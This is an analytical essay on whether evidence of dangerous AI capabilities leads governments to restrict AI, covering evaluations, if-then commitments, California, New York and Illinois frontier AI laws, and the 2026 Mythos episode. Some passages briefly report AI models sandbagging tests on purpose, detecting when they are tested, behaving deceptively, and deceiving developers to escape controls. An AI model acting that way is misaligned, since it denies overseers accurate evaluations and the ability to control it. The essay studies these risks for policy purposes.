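# Do demonstrated dangerous AI capabilities lead governments to restrict AI development?

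## Evidence of danger, restriction, and the steps between them

An AI system has a dangerous capability when it can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a beginner make a biological weapon. Companies and government institutes now test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, for these capabilities. When a test, a demonstration or an accident reveals one, a government can restrict the system, ask its developer for voluntary safeguards, or do nothing.

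Many plans for AI safety assume that governments will restrict AI development once it is shown to be dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, based its 2023 safety policy partly on that assumption. Anthropic (2026) recalled hoping that by the time models reached the higher levels of danger, the world would see the problem clearly and governments would help with safeguards too difficult for one company alone. Others hope for a warning shot, an event that makes a larger future danger vivid without itself being a global catastrophe. If these expectations are right, the main job is to produce and publish good evidence. Otherwise, development will continue much as before while evidence accumulates, and anyone who waited for proof of danger before arguing for limits will have lost that time.

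### Kinds of evidence and degrees of restriction

Evidence of danger comes in three kinds. A dangerous capability evaluation tests a model under controlled conditions. For example, researchers might give it a hundred programs with known flaws and count how many it exploits. In a staged demonstration, someone shows an audience what a model can do, such as break into a mock company network while legislators watch. A real incident affects people who did not agree to a test, as when AI agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026.

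Evaluations, demonstrations and incidents persuade different people. Other researchers can repeat an evaluation, but its result is usually a percentage in a technical report, and the developer often sees it first. A demonstration is easy to understand, but sceptics can always ask how much of it the organisers set up. After an incident, nobody has to imagine the harm, though people may argue for months about how much of it the AI caused.

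Restrictions run from mild to strict, and a five-step scale keeps them apart:

1. **Voluntary testing.** In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, tested leading models and showed how easily users could "jailbreak" them, that is, talk them out of refusing dangerous requests.
2. **Required disclosure or audit.** California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act oblige frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.
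3. **Conditions on release.** California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
4. **Withdrawal of a released model.** The 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models is the example.
5. **Limits on training or development.** Here the example is only a proposal. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more powerful model to build the next one.

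Limits on development are a bigger step beyond withdrawal than the numbering suggests. If a government forbids a release or orders a model off the market, the developer can still train a stronger one and use it in house. Those measures are enough if the concern is misuse by customers, but they do little about the risk of a model acting against its developer's intentions, which could happen before release.

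### What an evaluation can establish

A model that exploits a software flaw in a test has shown that it can do so, but a failed test may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not find a way to bring it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore says that testing can establish a lower bound on what a system can do, but not an upper bound.

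Their best example comes from cybersecurity. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of memory error. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and prompts that surround a model, and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. An official who had used the 5% figure to measure the danger would have badly underestimated it, and could not have known this from the original result.

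*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a simple mathematical model of how tests can miss danger. It places danger on a single scale and defines the testers' estimate as the highest level at which any test succeeds. This estimate can never exceed the system's true level and usually falls below it. The chance of missing a system that has crossed a given threshold is exp(−S), where S is the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the system's true level. If the tests contribute one unit of sensitivity for each unit of danger, they miss a system one unit past the threshold 37% of the time and a system two units past it 14% of the time. They will almost certainly miss a system that has only just crossed. A government that acts only when a test detects danger will therefore tend to act late. Better tests shorten the delay,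 but Bova and colleagues expect competition between AI companies to hold back investment in them.

In their model, a system fails every test above its true level, so there are no false alarms. In practice, an AI model may have memorised similar problems from its training data and look more able than it is. An easy test also proves little in either direction once models start to pass it. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. A worrying result is therefore much more informative than a reassuring one if the test was hard and close to the real task, but such tests are slow and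 expensive.

Barnett and Thiergart go further and conclude that evaluations should not be "the main determinant of policy decisions". Testing for early signs works only if milder abilities appear long enough before dangerous ones for someone to run the test and respond, and Barnett and Thiergart see no good reason to count on that. A misaligned system (one whose goals differ from what its developers intended) might also recognise the test and underperform on purpose. If training or internal use is itself dangerous, a test after training comes too late. They therefore consider a bad result the latest point at which to act.

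Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting frontier development. The conclusion suits that position, but the jump from 5% to 71% doesn't depend on it. Their argument undermines reliance on evaluations that find no danger, but gives no reason to ignore evaluations that do find it. They recommend "conservative red lines", under which a developer stops when an evaluation triggers and does not resume until it can make a principled case for safety. They predict that companies will instead reach for quick, incomplete fixes, or will say that the science of testing is too young to justify a halt.

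### If-then commitments

A company or regulator that makes an if-then commitment decides on its response before the evidence arrives. It commits that if a model has capability X, release or development will be delayed until safeguards Y are in place. These commitments appeal for political reasons as much as technical ones, because people who think the danger is near and people who think it is decades away can sign the same promise. The second group expects it to require little beyond testing.

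*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the fullest account of how to choose X, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has, through his spouse, a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He sets five criteria for a tripwire. There should be a plausible account of how the ability leads to harm. The safeguards should be difficult enough to need advance preparation, since one could put easier ones in place now. Without those safeguards, there should be a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The description should be specific enough to guide a test, and the ability should be one that might emerge fairly soon.

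This produced six candidate tripwires. The two for chemical and biological weapons are advising a non-expert and raising a moderately resourced state's programme to the level of top experts. The two for cyberattacks are raising such a state to the level of the leading intelligence services and greatly speeding up the discovery of new vulnerabilities. The other two are making mass persuasion much cheaper and automating AI research. Karnofsky thought the case for the cyber tripwires was weaker than for some of the others, because defenders can use the same ability to find and patch flaws.

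Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an earlier primer by the same author, describes the non-expert weapons case. The tripwire is a model that could advise a college-educated person with no relevant expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, well enough to give them a better than 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers approximate it. They start with cheap question-and-answer tests and move towards what Karnofsky calls limit evals, the hardest tests that are practical to run, such as having the model coach an amateur through a safe laboratory task of equal difficulty. To leave a buffer, the developer acts when the tests suggest that the tripwire is near. It must then make sure that determined users cannot extract the advice and that thieves cannot take the model's weights,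 the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has them could strip out its safeguards. If it cannot do both, it should neither release nor even store the model, which in practice probably means pausing development.

In the primer's timeline, companies would try out voluntary commitments, auditors and standards bodies would take them up, and regulators could begin to write the proven ones into law, "imaginably as soon as two or so years" after September 2024. That time has now passed. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to publish a safety framework, but let them choose most of what they will do if a model shows a dangerous capability.

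Anthropic, which made the best-known commitment, has since weakened it. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company promised to pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic would now not stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The 2024 primer had allowed for a similar "escape clause" in case a less careful rival came close to building more capable models, but expressed hope that this was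 not imminent. Anthropic replaced the pledge with a public roadmap of nonbinding goals and risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. In terms of the five degrees, it moved from a limit on its own development to disclosure.

Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 gives a rare first-hand account of whether crossing capability thresholds leads governments to act, though it doesn't mention the pause. The company had planned to cite the crossing of a threshold when urging other companies and governments to act. In practice it often could not tell whether its models had crossed one, and this uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for action by others. Meanwhile, policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and Anthropic wrote that government engagement was not happening "organically as AI becomes more capable or crosses certain thresholds". A company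 dropping a burdensome promise has a motive to blame ambiguous science and slow governments, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog commentary by thezvi, reports that many close observers consider the promise broken. Still, the admission about ambiguity is easier to believe because it undermines Anthropic's own earlier strategy.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a related criticism. Suppose someone had committed in 2020 to pause development if an AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since done this or come close, and development has not paused. Triggers are easy to pick in hindsight, and nobody had made such a commitment. But the example shows how a result that would once have seemed alarming can become ordinary before anyone has decided how to respond.

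### From evidence to law

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people in Washington who worked on health and transport policy to find out why some known problems reach the top of the agenda while others don't. He described three largely separate streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they ought to fix. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years and often without a particular crisis in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and pressure from organised interests. Occasionally a policy window opens, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Evidence of danger acts mainly on the problem stream, so a restriction still needs a drafted bill and the votes to pass it.

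In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", his term for sudden, relatively rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that attention alone was not enough to change policy. Much depended on whether an organised group was ready to use the event. Congress had been arguing about oil-spill liability for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

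Most AI evaluations are poor focusing events by Birkland's definition. Nobody is hurt, scores rise gradually from one model to the next, and specialists know the results well before the public does. If the theory applies to AI, real incidents should influence governments more than test results do, but even incidents should have little effect where no policy proposal is ready.

Together, the two theories suggest a chain of five steps. First, someone has to produce the evidence. Second, the people with power have to believe it. Third, they have to judge that it calls for restriction rather than some other response. Fourth, someone has to turn that judgement into a specific proposal. Fifth, the proposal has to survive the veto points, stages where one person or body can stop it, such as a committee, a filibuster or a presidential veto.

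Any of the steps can fail. GPT-4 Turbo's 5% is a failure to produce the evidence, and Anthropic's ambiguous biology results are a failure to make it convincing. Even convincing evidence may not persuade officials to restrict a system, because proof that it is dangerous is usually also proof that it is powerful. An official who learns that a model can find vulnerabilities quickly may want to restrict it, or may want the country's own defenders to have it first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that the risks are serious but still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly to keep authoritarian states from building the technology first. Restriction can be unlikely overall even if each step is likely to succeed. If each of the five steps succeeded seven times in ten, independently of the others, evidence would lead to restriction about 17% of the time.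 The steps are surely not independent, though, since a frightening enough event would help with all of them at once.

### Did the evidence cause the restriction?

A restriction that follows evidence of danger may have had other causes. We can better judge whether the evidence contributed by checking whether the timing fits, what the decision-makers cited, and what was already under way before the evidence appeared.

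Anthropic's most recent delay, though decided by a company and not a government, shows why timing alone can't establish that evidence of danger led to a restriction. On Monday 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had pushed back the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed this, and some experts thought the rumours overblown. The timing suggests that the rumoured breakthrough caused the pause, but Amodei said the decision was proactive and that no safety or security incident had triggered it. The company's earlier actions mostly support him. He had published a first essay on slowing frontier AI development earlier that autumn, and over recent months the company had moved dozens of technical staff to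 safety and security work. However, it had also just gone public, to protests outside its headquarters, so it had reasons both to look careful and to deny that anything had gone wrong. Most likely, a general worry about the pace of progress, and perhaps the criticism, mattered more than any single piece of evidence, but an outsider can't be sure.

For governments, the record of what was already under way is usually the most revealing of the three. Politicians cite vivid events because they are persuasive, even when arguing for measures they already wanted. An event may have changed only the date of a bill that already had the votes, but it may have been decisive for a bill that was stuck. Evidence can also change how strict a restriction is without being the reason it exists, as when legislators add a condition on release to a disclosure bill.

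People are also more likely to remember disasters that led to new rules, because these leave behind statutes, sometimes agencies, and stories that get retold. Chernobyl comes up often in discussions of nuclear policy, while few people could name a reactor fault that officials discussed and left alone. A collection of famous cases will therefore overstate how often danger leads to action, because the action is a large part of what made them famous. AI safety advocates sometimes make the opposite mistake and remember the warnings that governments ignored. Choosing cases by the evidence of danger rather than by the outcome addresses both problems, since it means counting vetoed bills and test results that no official ever mentioned alongside the cases that led to restrictions. Some cases will still be missing, because a company that holds a model back after a bad test result may never tell anyone.

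## California's vetoed safety bill and the state laws that followed

California nearly put legal conditions on the release of frontier models in 2024, when the evidence of danger was still thin. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 that February, both houses passed it by large margins, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Over the next two years the evidence grew much stronger, and California, New York and Illinois all enacted frontier AI laws that are milder than SB 1047.

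### How SB 1047 would have worked

The bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. The original developer's duties extended to many copies that others had modified less extensively.

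The duties concerned "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

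The bill required the developer to protect the model against theft before training began. By then, the developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control, and to have written a safety protocol describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. After training, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation. The bill forbade such release or use if an unreasonable risk remained.

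The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care throughout, a standard from negligence law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* notes that existing state law already makes people answer for injuries caused by a "want of ordinary care". A court would also have weighed a developer's safety protocol against those of companies with comparably powerful models. The state Attorney General could have sued for damages and, where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computation used in training, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model that just met the $100 million threshold, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million. The bill would also have required yearly independent audits from 2026, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and a nine-member Board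 of Frontier Models.

On the five-step scale, SB 1047 was mainly a condition on release, but it also covered models used only inside the company and set requirements for training. It did not limit development directly, because it set no ceiling on a model's abilities or on the computation used to train it. But if a developer's tests revealed an unreasonable risk that it could not reduce, the bill would have required the developer to keep the model out of use.

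### The fight over the bill

The Senate passed SB 1047 in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1, according to California Compute, an unofficial site about the legislation. The Assembly passed it on 28 August, and Fortune (2024) reported the vote that day as 41 to 9. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, amid concern that it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

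The bill would have placed the heaviest burden on companies that publish their models' weights, such as Meta. These companies cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and they would have had some responsibility for versions that others modified. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the requirements "not onerous". It pointed out that they applied only to models costing over $100 million in computing power, that developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments, and that the shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's own control. The limit on the shutdown duty addressed the fear that every downloaded model would need a "kill switch", but not the concern about modified copies.

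In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve. He accepted that a California-only law might be warranted, but said "it must be based on empirical evidence and science".

Most of his specific objections concerned the bill's design. It regulated models by their cost and computation, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He had the industry's importance to the state in mind too, noting early in the message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI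 companies and warning against curtailing innovation.

### Would better evidence have saved it?

The test results available in September 2024 gave Newsom some grounds for calling the evidence inadequate. RAND, an American research institute, had asked teams to plan a mock biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. In January it reported that the model made no significant difference to how workable the plans were. OpenAI published a trial the same month with 100 participants, half of whom had doctorates in biology. Those with GPT-4 did at most slightly better, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 Turbo's success at exploiting software flaws that summer, in tests for Project Naptime, was more worrying, but the flaws were in small test programs, not real infrastructure.

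The clearest warning came on 12 September, about two weeks before the veto, when OpenAI rated its new o1 models a "medium" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI chose this rating, the second of its four levels, because the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Newsom did not cite this rating or any other evaluation, or say what result would have changed his mind.

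If a large trial had shown that a chatbot made beginners much better at producing a pathogen, it would have met Newsom's demand for evidence. It would also have weakened his complaint about deployment settings, because instructions for a weapon are dangerous even when they come from an ordinary chatbot. But it wouldn't have made the bill cheaper for the industry, and it might have made the bill's threshold harder to defend. If a small model had produced the result, Newsom could have cited it as proof that the bill regulated the wrong systems.

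Newsom's later decisions reveal more about his reasons than his veto message does. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies only to models trained with a large amount of computation, and it adds a revenue test for the fuller duties. Like the vetoed bill, it would miss a small, specialised model from a small company. He evidently accepted that weakness in a law that required much less of developers. His objections to the vetoed bill's design may have been sincere, but the weight of its duties probably mattered more.

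### The expert panel

In the same month that he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three experts to help California develop an approach to AI. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill. Their group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June 2025. It took no position on any particular bill, but it described what had changed since the veto.

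The California Report on Frontier AI Policy found that evidence of danger had grown even since its draft in March. By February OpenAI rated its models "medium" for cybersecurity and autonomy as well as for weapons. In April it wrote that they were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which is close to the non-expert tripwire that Karnofsky had proposed. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the company's early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. New results also suggested that models could often detect when someone was testing them.

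Some of the new evidence supported Newsom's objection to the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, which in the panel's view showed that developers now needed less computation to reach a given level of performance. As this trend continues, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations will miss more capable models unless officials keep lowering it.

Bommasani and colleagues still classed the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as unclear but growing. Much of what they cited came from companies reporting on their own models. But they did not conclude that the state should wait, observing that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. They mainly recommended policies that produce evidence: published safety information, third-party assessment, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful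 incidents. The governor had asked for better evidence, and they gave him a case for laws that would collect it. Companies could also accept these laws much more easily than a ban on unsafe releases.

### Disclosure becomes law in California and New York

Wiener tailored his next bill, SB 53, to win Newsom's support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025). The Assembly committee that had defended SB 1047 called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch" in its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The Senate had already approved the bill 37 to 0. An earlier draft would have made developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the committee stressed that developers would not have to keep that ability.

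Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their risk frameworks and follow them. It also creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protects whistleblowers and sets a civil penalty for noncompliance (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). It belongs at the second step of the scale.

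*Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), a news report reposted on a blog, describes the signing of the lighter bill as the end of a lobbying battle with OpenAI and Meta.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter than SB 53 until amendments brought it close to the California law. Early in 2025 the state's lawmakers were considering annual third-party audits, according to a survey of state bills by Bommasani and colleagues. The version the legislature passed that June still forbade large developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after lawmakers agreed to the amendments. These turned it into a disclosure law by removing the ban on deployment, and they cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

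In both states, a majority of legislators voted to forbid dangerous releases before the governor insisted on something milder. The legislators voted without the stronger evidence that came later.

### Illinois adds annual audits

Illinois went further than either state when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts with both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits do not begin until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

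The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, gives the auditor access to unredacted safety documents and bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. Developers must also send the state summaries, every three months by default, of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must report a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The bill forbids large developers to develop a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, but a company can satisfy this restriction on development by filing the statement and paying a fee.

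The auditor mainly checks whether the company complied with the law, including its own published framework. A company could do everything in its framework, have an auditor confirm it, and still release something dangerous. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged this gap to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. SB 315 therefore stays at the second step, though at the demanding end of it.

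Only five senators voted against the bill, and the House passed it unanimously. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, but TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

At the signing, the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, argued that the harms were no longer theoretical. He spoke of an AI-inspired mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility, and alluded to Mythos, the Anthropic model that the company had called too dangerous to release to the public. These events may have helped the bill pass so easily, but they cannot explain the origin of its most distinctive requirement, annual audits. SB 1047 had included annual audits in 2024, and according to Bommasani and colleagues, Illinois legislators were already considering them in the first half of 2025, well before Mythos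 appeared.

### California's voluntary verifiers

Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems that summer. The law requires a state agency, by 1 January 2028, to select and oversee "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. He also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

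An early version of SB 813 would have let private bodies certify models as safe and given developers of certified models a presumption in court that they had taken reasonable care. Legislators dropped that protection and later a proposed state commission, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the final version as a voluntary framework. The law belongs at the first step of the scale. AB 1405's registry of auditors makes the audits that other laws require more trustworthy, but it doesn't restrict any model.

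McNerney, the bill's author, cited evidence, learned "just this week," about the threat from powerful AI systems working with agents. But the Assembly had already passed the bill 67 to 6 on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), so evidence from the week of the signing came too late to influence that vote. McNerney also credited Newsom's expert panel, which had recommended third-party assessment more than a year before. The panel's influence is more plausible, since the final law closely follows that recommendation.

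### Growing evidence or lower cost

California's legislature approved a ban on unreasonably risky releases in 2024, when trials were finding little or no added danger. By September 2026 the evidence was far stronger, but the state was setting up voluntary assessment. If growing evidence explained which laws passed, the stricter ones should have come later. The disclosure laws did move somewhat in that direction, since Illinois added annual audits and internal-use reports to the California model. Newer evidence about deceptive models may well have influenced the details, but it did not bring back the ban on release or the duty to be able to shut a model down.

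Cost fits the pattern better. SB 1047's penalties rose with the cost of the model and started at around $10 million for the least expensive one it covered. In Illinois, the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to need the audit. Publishing a framework adds little expense for companies that already have one. The companies also wanted to avoid different rules in every state, while some in Washington were trying to override state AI laws altogether. Dougherty reports that an OpenAI representative told Illinois senators that laws aligned with those of California and New York could create "a de facto national direction".

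Companies did not decide every outcome, however. SB 1047 failed despite Anthropic's cautious support, SB 53 passed after a fight with OpenAI and Meta, and TechNet could not keep the audits out of SB 315. California's legislators also refused to give certified developers the legal protection proposed in an early version of SB 813. The governors' willingness to impose burdens on companies mattered most. Newsom and Hochul could each stop a bill, and supporters in both states gave up the harshest provisions to get a signature.

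The evidence may have done more to make inaction hard to defend than to make the laws strict. But Newsom had promised some kind of law in his veto message, before most of that evidence existed. The results of 2025 might have persuaded him to sign SB 1047, but the legislature never sent it to him again. Wiener, who had the strongest reason to find out whether Newsom would sign it, chose to write a weaker bill.

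## Claude Mythos and the US government, April to June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. No legislature had voted on the order. Ten days earlier President Trump had signed an executive order stating that it created no licensing requirement for AI models. The shutdown was in effect the withdrawal of a released model, a stricter measure than the release conditions Newsom had vetoed in California.

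### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of both models, on 7 April 2026 and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had in a few weeks found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, 16 years old, was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to full control of a machine. Anthropic said that the model did nearly all of this work without human steering.

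Anthropic had a commercial interest in these claims, but outsiders could check some of them because the maintainers of all three programs had already patched the flaws. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later that it had known the details. Outsiders could not yet verify the total.

Instead of releasing the model, Anthropic limited access to a dozen launch partners, including itself, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic called this Project Glasswing.

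Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) published independent figures in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It first gave the model "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, and no model had completed any of these before April 2025.

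The institute's harder test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. The institute estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. These successes show that the model can carry out the simulated attack, but ten attempts are too few to measure its success rate well, since 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

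The simulated network was an easy target, with no defenders watching it and little defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network. It could not say how the model would do against a well-defended one. Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the office-computer part, so the test did not show what it could do with the rest. Its results were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so a patient attacker with more money might get further. As Barnett and Thiergart argued about testing in general, such results set a lower bound on what a model can do.

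Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. The NSA declined to comment to the Associated Press (AP), whose report KIRO 7 carried. An unnamed US official told the AP that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours during a joint exercise, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports*. Officials also said that Mythos had found the flaws but not exploited them, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing*. Finding a flaw is much less than breaking in, so Warner's version probably overstates the result, but even the official's version would worry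 anyone responsible for those systems.

### A voluntary executive order

President Biden had ordered AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release. Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term, and three days later signed one of his own that effectively ended the testing requirements. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* credits Mythos with the administration's later change of direction.

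On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of large banks at the Treasury to make sure they knew of the risk and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026) gives a similar account, citing two people familiar with the matter. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing on 30 April, so it was already limiting who could use the model six weeks before the Commerce Department's letter.

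The White House then split over the third step in the chain from evidence to law, whether the danger called for restriction. Both groups believed the evidence. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* describes one group, including Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, that saw a national security emergency. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and his allies in venture capital saw a competitive asset that needed protection from regulation.

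The compromise was an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying in. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Sacks had telephoned the president that morning. He reportedly said the industry feared that voluntary reviews would become a licensing system and hand China the lead. Trump said afterwards that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. But days before the cancellation, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's own movement had urged him to make testing mandatory.

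Frazier and Rozenshtein, who both write on AI law, considered the draft about as modest as a federal measure could be. They warned that without an orderly process, the government would respond to the next AI threat with whatever a White House under pressure could "cook up in short order". The letter to Anthropic came 17 days later.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The draft had given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners received it, and some in the industry had wanted 14 days. The signed version allowed up to 30 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the agencies had to consult.

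Much of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns the government's own defences. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse through which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities, which the director of the NSA would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model qualified, give the government early access and help choose the trusted partners, but faced no penalty for declining to do any of these. The order says that its section on model releases does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

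The order belongs at the first step of the scale, voluntary testing. It is also only half of an if-then commitment. The agencies were to decide how capable a model had to be to count as covered, but the order required no safeguard or delay once a model reached that level.

### Eighteen days offline

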